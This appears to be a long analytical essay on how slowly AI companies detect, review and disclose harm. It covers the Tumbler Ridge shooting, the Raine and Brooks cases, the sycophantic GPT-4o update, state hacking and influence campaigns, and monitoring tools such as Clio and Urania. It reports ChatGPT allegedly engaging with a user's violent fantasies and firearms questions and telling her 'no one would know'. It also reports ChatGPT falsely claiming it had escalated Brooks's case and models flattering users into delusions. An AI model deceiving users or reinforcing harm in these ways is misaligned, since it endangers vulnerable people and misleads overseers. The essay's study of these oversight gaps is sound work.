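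OpenAI may have adopted the new criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts to refine them "several months ago", and had already changed its referral protocol over that period. If the looser test was in force by the end of 2025, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned, and might have referred this one before February. The letter covers what OpenAI would do with a newly discovered account, but OpenAI may have missed its chance by not reopening an old case.

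Solomon, the minister, asked for this kind of review in March 2026. He told Altman to have OpenAI look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review could find another dangerous person, but it could also send the police many old messages from people who had long since calmed down.

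In April, Altman apologised in a public letter to the town, writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. On September 2, 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also filed complaints. The suits accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. By September 18, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss victims' and families' cases, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

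Three days later, British Columbia announced its own suit in California. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

OpenAI tried to keep the chats sealed in court. On December 3, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request and allowed only narrow redactions, including for guidance on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The amended complaints became public on December 8. They quote from the conversations, but the full logs remain under seal while the parties negotiate what to release.

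OpenAI filed another motion to dismiss in early December, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. The court plans to hear it on February 11, 2027, and has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

### What did ChatGPT say to her?

The plaintiffs say ChatGPT engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year. In spring 2025, according to the complaint, she wrote that she thought about "a mass casualty attack". ChatGPT replied that dark thoughts without an intention to act were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered doing bad things, but hadn't done them. *Barbie with a body count* (Johnson, 2026) describes this and several other exchanges from the filings.

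ChatGPT's first reply would have reassured someone frightened by an unwanted thought, but it didn't suit a person who had just described wanting to hurt people. Her correction should have made that clear.

In another exchange, she asked whether she should carry out a shooting at a shopping mall in Edmonton, and later wrote that she was going to. ChatGPT allegedly told her, "I'm not calling the cops." When she pointed out that a bot couldn't call them, it agreed and added, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." This was false, because OpenAI was using software to scan ChatGPT conversations, and its staff could read them.

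The complaint also says ChatGPT gave her advice on firearms, helped her with a weapon part she had made, and wrote a fake news story based on her wish to kill. It says ChatGPT told her she would be "infamous" if she killed enough people and, on the day of the attack, answered a question about the timing of school shootings.

OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her prompts more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It also says more than 10,000 messages contain no mention of the school or any plaintiff.

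These accounts don't contradict each other. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's filing does not necessarily deny that ChatGPT wrote what the plaintiffs quote. The public has excerpts chosen by the plaintiffs and totals chosen by OpenAI. To weigh them, an outsider would need to know how many violent requests she made and what share of them ChatGPT answered. If she had made 2,000 such requests and ChatGPT had refused 1,800, it would still have answered 200. The refusals may also include requests that had nothing to do with violence.

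OpenAI's count of 1,800 refusals helps its defence of ChatGPT but weakens its defence of its monitoring. Spread over a year, that would be about five a day, which should have been enough for an account-level system to flag her. The count is less damaging if many of the refusals came after the ban, when OpenAI says it did not know about her second account.

Although the school's name does not appear in the conversations, the complaint says they covered other possible targets, including the Edmonton mall and a high-rise in Calgary. Police in Tumbler Ridge would not have known from those messages that the school was in danger, but they would have had good reason to visit her.

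### Could the police have stopped her?

A report in June 2025 would probably have led the police to the right person. She had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI may have had account details that would have helped confirm her identity. Officers could have spoken to her and her family, asked about guns in the house, and arranged a mental health assessment. Canadian law also lets the police seize a person's weapons on safety grounds with a judge's warrant, even without a criminal charge.

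The effect of a report would have depended partly on what the RCMP already knew about her. If officers had been to the house before over guns or her mental health, a warning from OpenAI could have led them to reassess what they had on file, or they might have treated it as nothing new. If they had never heard of her, they would have had only the chats, which she could have told them were all fiction.

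The effect of any action would also have had to last eight months. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an 80% chance of a police visit, a 50% chance that the visit would lead to treatment or the removal of guns, and a 40% chance that this would still prevent an attack the following February. The chance of stopping her would then have been 16%. Since eight people were killed, one report would have saved about 1.3 lives on average.

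US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy in the attack, ABC News reports. They say she chatted with the teenage shooter for months, gave her advice, and agreed to livestream the attack and not to call the police. The charge is unproven. If it is true, an investigation of the shooter's online contacts might have uncovered the plan. The shooter would also have had encouragement from a person, so she might have carried out the attack even if ChatGPT had refused every request.

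### Hindsight

The estimate of 1.3 lives is for a person we now know became a killer, which the reviewers in June 2025 did not know. Suppose OpenAI had banned 100 users whose messages looked like hers, and only one of them would ever attack anyone. At the same 16% chance of success, the company would have had to report about 78 of them, on average, to save one life. Reporting that many people may still be worthwhile, but the decision is much harder than it seems when we read her messages after the attack.

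People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A remark about guns that a reviewer might have taken for bravado in June looks like a warning after February. The excerpts in the complaints strengthen this bias because lawyers selected them from a very large number of messages, knowing what she later did.

The plaintiffs have a good answer to the hindsight objection, because employees reportedly urged a referral at the time. If trained investigators saw a credible threat in June, hindsight can't be the only reason it looks like one now. Their warning would be stronger evidence if we knew how often they made similar recommendations. A team that recommended three referrals that year and was right about one deserved a great deal of trust, but if it recommended 300, leaders had more reason to hesitate over any one of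 them.

The dates of the messages also matter. Johnson describes an exchange from about six months before the attack, in which the shooter discussed how people would see her after a shooting, so the June reviewers could not have seen it. If she wrote before the ban that she was going to attack the Edmonton mall, OpenAI would have great difficulty explaining why this was not credible planning. If she wrote it afterwards, it is relevant to OpenAI's failure to monitor her second account but not to the June decision.

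OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same weakness, because the company made it after learning what she had done. A fairer test would mix her messages as they stood in June 2025 with those of many other banned users and give them to reviewers who didn't recognise the case. The new criteria would be an improvement if reviewers using them picked out her account and only a few others. If they picked out half the accounts, OpenAI would have lowered its threshold without getting better at telling who is dangerous.

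### Detection, judgement and re-entry

Detection eventually worked on the first account. The software flagged it, and people read the messages eight months before the attack. An earlier flag might have helped, since the complaint describes violent messages from that spring, but OpenAI knew enough in June to ban her, and its staff discussed calling the police. A more sensitive classifier would have brought the same decision forward by a few weeks or months.

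The next failure was one of judgement. OpenAI has in effect conceded that it made the wrong decision, since Altman has apologised for it and O'Leary says the company would decide differently now. That doesn't settle whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. If the reviewers applied a narrow rule in good faith, the remedy is a better rule. If executives overruled their own investigators to protect the company's image, as the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies, a better rule would do little good, because executives could override it too.

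The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, and she opened another account. It may even have made her harder to monitor, because her history was not linked to the new account. Detection then failed a second time, as OpenAI did not discover who she was despite months of alleged conversations about mass murder on that account.

This second failure of detection is harder to excuse than missing a new attacker among a billion users, because the people OpenAI has banned for violence are a far smaller and riskier group. Suppose one in 1,000 of those who return is planning an attack, compared with one in a million users overall. The detector from the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, would then have a precision of about 47% instead of 0.09%, and it would produce few enough flags for people to read them all.

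To do this, OpenAI would have to recognise returning users reliably, which it failed to do here. It could ask everyone for proof of identity, but then more than a billion people would have to identify themselves so that it could find a very few. This difficulty strengthens the case for a prompt referral, because even if a banned user opened a new account or moved to another chatbot, the police would still know her name and where she lived.

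## How long can harm go unnoticed?

On the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, OpenAI's software raised a flag eight months before the attack, so the costly delay came after detection. In other cases nobody at the company seems to have noticed anything until the user or a bereaved parent got in touch. It helps to divide the time into four parts:

- **Detection lag** runs from the first harmful message to the first flag.
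- **Review delay** runs from the flag to the moment a person reads the conversation.
- **Action delay** runs from that reading to a ban, an alert, a referral or a repair of the model.
- **Disclosure delay** runs from the action to the day the public learns of the case.

Suppose a user starts planning a fraud on March 1. A classifier flags the account on March 3, a reviewer reads the chats on March 20, the company bans the user on March 21, and it publishes the case on September 1. A better classifier could save at most two days, and more reviewers could save up to 17. The longest wait, more than five months, is between the ban and publication, after the company has already detected the fraud.

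### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about suicidal thoughts, and on April 11, 2025, he died by suicide. His parents learned about the conversations when they searched his devices. Fortune (2025) reported on their lawsuit against OpenAI that August.

According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's main court filing, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family's lawyers say OpenAI could have stopped these conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but chose not to do so for suicide and self-harm.

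If they are right, the detection lag was short, but no one ever reviewed the flags. The software was raising them about four months before he died, and no one was assigned to read them. This fits OpenAI's priorities at the time, since its investigators were not yet looking for users in distress.

Some of the scores may have been produced after his death, though. The complaint attributes at least one of them to OpenAI's Moderation API, a scoring tool that outside developers can also use. If the lawyers ran his messages through the tool later, the scores show only what OpenAI could have detected. The failure would then lie in detection rather than review, even though OpenAI had a tool that picked up the danger.

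OpenAI could have counted flags per account, even though it could not have had someone read every message that a classifier flagged. For example, a rule that sent an account to a reviewer after ten flagged messages in a week would have missed him in December but caught him by April. Whether such a rule is practical depends on how many other users reach that threshold, which only OpenAI can count.

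A running count would also have made up for errors on single items. Hours before his death, according to the complaint, he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and it scored 0% for self-harm. Anyone who had read the messages from the previous months would have understood what it showed.

The lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI knew how to make it stop. The comparison is imperfect, because refusing to provide song lyrics does the user no harm, while ending a chat with a suicidal teenager at four in the morning could leave him with nobody to talk to. That risk is a reason to bring in a person, but it doesn't justify leaving the flags unread.

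OpenAI said in a November 2025 court response that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also says the lawsuit quotes "selective portions" of the chats, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal, PolitiFact reports.

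The family's complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's account of his history. These points bear on what caused his death, and a court may find them persuasive, but they don't explain the delay. ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times by suggesting he seek help, and any of those occasions could have prompted a person to look at the conversation.

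### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged this belief for about three weeks, across 300 hours and more than a million words. According to Nolan (2025), Brooks broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and a former OpenAI researcher's study of the conversation shows how quickly such a delusion can take hold.

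Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, studied the whole transcript of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

The tools were classifiers for studying emotional well-being in chats. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed them together and released them publicly in March 2025, two months before Brooks's delusion. Adler ran some of them on parts of the finished transcript. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

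These classifiers examine the chatbot's replies, so they can catch a case like this even if the user shows no distress. But the percentages don't show how well the classifiers would work as an alarm. Chatbots often agree with people, and even someone planning a birthday party may get unwavering agreement. If most ordinary chats got similar scores, a high score would mean little. A provider could test this by running the classifiers on a random sample of chats, and could then look for users who get such replies for many hours a day over many days.

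OpenAI had called the project a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers in its product. Futurism noted that OpenAI hadn't said it was using them. Adler told Nolan that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI noticed Brooks's state during those three weeks, before he reported it himself.

His report was then delayed further. He first asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it falsely told him that it had done so and that the case was marked "for human review as a high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. A user who believed ChatGPT might have waited for OpenAI to respond instead of reporting the conversation another way.

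Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. In reply, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked for his report to be sent to the Trust & Safety team, he got a general message about chatbots' mistakes. He wrote again with files of excerpts but still got no sign that anyone had read them.

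Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI here, because its support team gets an enormous number of questions and many of the staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress and begun to encourage breaks in long sessions. Those changes may shorten future delusions, but they don't help complaints get from the support desk to the people who could act on them.

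### The GPT-4o update

A few weeks before Brooks's ordeal, OpenAI had dealt with a related problem in days. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

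The release finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

OpenAI's test results before the release had mostly looked good, but its automated tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and its release process didn't include a test for it. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

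The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably pushed the model towards agreeable answers. Users' approval in the trial then helped decide whether the model was good enough to release. People who enjoy flattery would reward it both in training and in the trial, so adding more participants would not have fixed the problem.

The testers' unease was effectively the first warning, and the five-day count leaves out the time between it and the release. OpenAI still acted far faster than it did for Brooks, partly because a fault in a new model reaches all its users at once, so complaints and odd usage figures pile up quickly. A delusion in one account barely changes the overall figures.

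The quick rollback did not make the episode harmless. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had been vulnerable to serious harm from flattery, a rate made up for illustration, up to 5,000 such people could have used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it. Sycophancy also continued after the old version returned, as Brooks's experience in May shows.

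### Spies, hackers and propagandists

Companies describe organised misuse in threat reports, which often give some dates but rarely the date on which the misuse began.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. It announced the case on November 13, about two months after detection, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The announcement doesn't include a start date, so the campaign could have run for days or months before Anthropic detected it.

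Ten days is quick for an investigation but long for an automated attack. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. At the attack's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. As in most cases of organised misuse, the company also had to decide whether to ban the first account at once. A ban stops that account, but it also warns the group and may hide the rest of the network.

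Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It came out on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, so the public learned of the latest cases within about six weeks of their disruption and of the earliest after eight or nine months. In one case, criminals stole a customer's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Three weeks is a long time for these attackers, who in another break-in went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

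A user can keep their account after ChatGPT refuses a harmful request. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

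OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) doesn't date the ban, but the company's investigators recorded how many views the campaign's videos had on November 28, so they were working on the case within about six weeks of the first request. OpenAI published the report on February 25, 2026. At least some of the four months between the request and publication was therefore spent investigating and writing, rather than finding the user.

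Two later reports have even fewer usable dates. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of banned accounts but doesn't give the dates when they were first used or when they were banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 25, 2026) describes accounts that promoted a fake research institute. The institute's website dates from February 2025, but its operators may have started using ChatGPT much later. OpenAI's investigators checked the site on July 17, 2026, more than five weeks before the company published the report.

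A long delay before public disclosure does less harm if the company has already warned the people at risk. Anthropic warned affected organisations during its ten-day investigation, and it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies. The delay matters more for outside researchers and for possible victims the company hasn't identified.

### The dates side by side

| Case | Interval | Length | Source and certainty of the dates |
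|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Weekly flags to death, with no known human review | December 2024 to April 11, 2025: about four months | Edelson PC. Date of death firm; flags alleged |
| Adam Raine | Death to press coverage of the lawsuit | April 11 to late August 2025: over four months | Edelson PC and Fortune. Firm |
| Allan Brooks | Start of delusion to his own realisation | About three weeks in May 2025 | Nolan and Adler. Fairly firm, from the transcript |
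| GPT-4o update | First release to completed withdrawal | April 24 to about April 29, 2025: five days | OpenAI. Firm, from the company's own account |
| Tumbler Ridge | Ban to public confirmation | June 2025 to February 21, 2026: about eight months | OpenAI's letter and news reports. Firm to the month |
| Spying campaign | Detection to end of the main investigation | Ten days from mid-September 2025 | Anthropic. Approximate; start of misuse unknown |
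| Spying campaign | Detection to publication | Mid-September to November 13, 2025: two months | Anthropic. Publication firm, detection approximate |
| Smear campaign | First known request to publication | Mid-October 2025 to February 25, 2026: four months | OpenAI. Request approximate; ban undated |
| Anthropic's 2026 cases | Disruption to publication | Up to about nine months | Anthropic and The Next Web. A range for the whole group |

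The longest part of the delay differs from case to case. It was detection for Brooks, review for Raine (if the complaint is accurate), and action for the Tumbler Ridge shooter. For much organised misuse it may be disclosure, but nobody can be sure without knowing when the misuse started.

### What makes delays longer?

Harm can build up slowly. Raine's chats moved from geometry to loneliness to suicide, and no single message marks when the harm began. Counting from his first dark remarks in late autumn, rather than from the flags in December, would make the detection lag several weeks longer. Researchers found a similar drift, from practical use to a consuming fixation, in some of the 17 reported cases of delusion they examined (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025).

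A slow build-up can still end suddenly, so reviewing a conversation even a day later can be too late. On April 25, 2025, a man with serious mental illness, who believed OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT, told the chatbot he planned to "spill blood". Its first replies appeared to encourage him, but then its safety filters took effect and it urged him to seek help. Nolan writes that police shot him dead the same day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

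Outsiders can see traces of propaganda and hacking but not of a private delusion, and the deluded user may be in no condition to report it. OpenAI began investigating one Russian-linked account after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic also finds misuse through intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. By contrast, one man says ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania that nearly killed him. He needed six months before he was ready to read the chat logs, and he sued OpenAI in July 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

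**Having too few staff** lengthens the review delay because flags wait unread in a queue. Brooks's emails show that the customer support queue matters too, because users with a serious complaint may not know where else to send it.

**New accounts.** Organised groups can return with new accounts after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation it called "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported a ban on more accounts working for the same operation. The operators may have returned at any point in between.

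The most important reason harm goes unnoticed may be that nobody is looking for it, because extra reviewers or a more accurate classifier can't help if the company has no category for the harm. OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus".

Part of the remedy for an unforeseen harm is to search past conversations. Once a company has defined a new category of harm, it can run a classifier for it over the conversations it still holds and find people it overlooked, but it cannot search those it has already deleted.

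### Why the known cases can't give an average

An average of the lengths in the table would be meaningless. Suppose there are 100 harmful cases. The provider finds 60 within a day and deals with them quietly. Another ten take 90 days to find and end up in the newspapers, and nobody ever finds the other 30.

A newspaper reader would conclude that detection takes 90 days. The provider, averaging the 70 cases it found, would get about 14 days. Neither figure describes all 100 cases, because 30 have no detection date. The median for all 100 would be one day, since the provider found more than half of them within a day. But if it had found the same 70 cases and missed 100 instead of 30, the median case would be undetected.

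The real collections are selective in similar ways. The 17 cases of delusion came from news articles published between April and June 2025, so each was striking enough for a journalist to describe in detail. Lawsuits tend to follow deaths and severe injuries. Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases it has found, which "aren't typical misuse". Its study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so an account banned after two messages would probably not qualify.

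Lists of known harms will also make delays seem to have shortened recently, even if nothing has improved. A harm that began in October 2026 and takes a year to come to light won't appear in any list until October 2027. A list made today of harms that began in 2026 therefore contains only the ones that surfaced quickly.

### What could companies publish?

A provider's own records should show when a user sent a message, when software flagged it, when a reviewer opened it and when the company acted. For each kind of harm, the provider could publish the median review delay and action delay, and the delays that the slowest tenth of cases exceed. The slow cases matter because the median can be one hour even if one flag in ten waits a week.

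To measure detection lag, staff would have to search the history of each confirmed case for the first harmful message. They would sometimes disagree about which message that was, but even a rough date would be more than the threat reports usually offer. A provider could also report what share of cases it learned about from outsiders rather than from its own systems. If that share is high, its detectors are probably missing a lot.

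None of this would reveal the cases that nobody finds. To estimate how common those are, a company could have testers hold invented conversations through ordinary-looking accounts and record how long each takes to reach a reviewer and how many never do. The results would depend on how realistic the conversations were. Publishing very precise times could help an attacker work out how long they have before a reviewer sees their conversations, but quarterly figures for broad categories would reveal little.

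No major provider appears to publish such times regularly. Anthropic's ten-day investigation and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o weekend are useful, but each covers one episode that the company chose to describe. OpenAI's publications on mental health mostly concern the quality of replies. In October 2025, for instance, it reported that a new model gave 39% to 52% fewer bad responses than GPT-4o in sensitive conversations, according to Platformer. Such an improvement need not shorten the wait for people who need a human reviewer.

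Santa Clara University notes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Whether they publish figures on how long harm went unnoticed would be a good test of this, because some of those figures are bound to be embarrassing. OpenAI's forthcoming Community Safety Report would be an obvious place to publish them.

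## Can harm be found without people reading individual chats?

Providers train classifiers to find harms they already know about. Discovering a new one requires noticing what many conversations have in common, but having people read thousands of private chats would be slow and intrusive. In **aggregate analysis**, software processes the conversations and staff see only the patterns it finds.

### How Clio works

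Anthropic introduced Clio, the best-documented system of this kind, in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*. A woman might ask Claude how to tell her boss, whom she names, about her diabetes.

1. A model writes a short summary of the conversation, such as "the user wants to discuss a health condition with an employer". Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
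2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts summaries with similar numbers in the same group.
3. Clio drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description for the group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

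Staff can read the description of the woman's group but not her chat. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are probably messier than artificial ones, and a broad topic is easier to recognise than a sign of danger.

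In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final descriptions contained private information. But each description covers many conversations, so the audit tested far fewer than 5,000 descriptions and could easily have missed a rare leak.

### Mistakes that Clio exposed

Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. A Claude model gave each chat in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each group's average score with the share of its chats that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly matched (a correlation of 0.71), and the groups where they differed helped identify possible mistakes.

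The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because a CV is full of personal details and looks like an attempt to track someone. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of the chats in a group about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence.

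This comparison treats the concern score as correct, so it can't reveal a mistake that the Claude model and the classifiers both make. It can still reveal whole categories of error with little effort.

Clio can also find abuse that isn't visible in any single chat. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the chats broke Anthropic's rules, but together they were evidence of a spam network, which Anthropic banned.

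To ban accounts, a company must know which ones are involved. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that data is automatically anonymised when the company uses Clio for research or to study overall use of its products. In safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link results to accounts. If a group of conversations looks suspicious, designated staff may read them. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically on the basis of a Clio group. So when Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, people still read chats, but Clio helps them choose which ones.

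### Measuring distress and loss of judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for chats that might weaken people's own judgement. They studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from about a week in December 2025. In roughly 1,100 of them (0.076%), Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. About one chat in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis.

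In 0.048% of chats, the user showed signs of having actually come to hold a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people may act on a false belief without mentioning it to the chatbot. They also analyzed each chat separately, so they could have missed a belief that grew over several conversations.

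Some of the group descriptions would have been useful to OpenAI in the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT was encouraging Allan Brooks's mathematical delusion. In one group, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to tell users that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. A provider would learn from such descriptions that its chatbot was reinforcing delusions, without learning which users were affected.

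The rates are less certain than they look. The published margin of error for the 0.048% figure, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the model that rated the chats. In a validation test, more than 95% of that model's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, so a "severe" rating could count as close even if the person had chosen "moderate". If the model wrongly rated one ordinary chat in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% figure. An initial filter caused errors in the other direction by discarding about a tenth of the relevant chats.

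Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to chats with a moderate or severe potential to distort their judgement. A provider that relies on complaints will therefore miss many of these cases.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers sycophancy, a less extreme problem. The company sampled a million chats from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was sycophantic in 18% of chats where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't.

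Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training conversations. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. The company can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because other things also changed between the models.

Other estimates use different units. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that 2.9% of Claude conversations are emotional, which includes ordinary requests for advice and company. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for emotional reliance on ChatGPT is a share of weekly users, and the share of messages is 0.03%, according to The Star (2025). Someone who has 20 chats in a week, one of them alarming, counts fully in a share of users, but only 5% of their chats count in a share of conversations.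 We therefore can't use these figures to rank the companies.

### When nobody can check the chats

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each use it to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every chat, and the researchers received only group descriptions and counts.

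A badly worded question can put chats in the wrong category, and "because no one can read the underlying conversations, these errors are hard to catch", according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The pilot's researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on chats with Claude, whose users bring it different kinds of tasks.

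The errors may also make harm look more common than it is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions for writing them favour clear descriptions of harm. If a researcher asks Claude what went wrong in each chat and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every chat.

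Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. The specialists identified nobody, although they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) doubt that this is enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, they tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and found that layered protections without a mathematical guarantee can leak private information. They argue that the Imperial audit did not consider a determined enough attacker. Anthropic considers such an attack possible, but its difficulty "far out of proportion to the reward". Kairouz also helped design a rival system at Google that has a mathematical guarantee.

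### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds enough random noise to an analysis that its results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how much the results can depend on one conversation. A smaller epsilon means more privacy but less accurate results.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance in some versions. That factor is about 1.04 when ε is 0.04, but about 22,000 when ε is 10, which is a weak guarantee.

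*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to chat summaries. It describes the Google system that Kairouz worked on, which adds noise when it groups chats and again when it counts keywords in each group. The model that writes a group's description receives only the most common keywords, not the chats, so it can't repeat private details from the chats.

This protection makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. Urania captured 72% of the copy's topics at its weakest privacy setting, but only 8% at its strongest. The number of groups also fell, from about 3,700 to 300.

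More data can help, because the noise does not increase as the groups grow. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, ran Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups without looking at any images or individual prompts, and kept the total epsilon for all their statistics to at most 0.04.

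They studied advertising, teaching and viral trends, not harm, and rare harm would be much harder to find. With an epsilon of 0.04, the standard method would typically make a single count wrong by about 25. An error that size hardly matters for a group of 20,000 people, but it would hide a dangerous new habit shared by 20.

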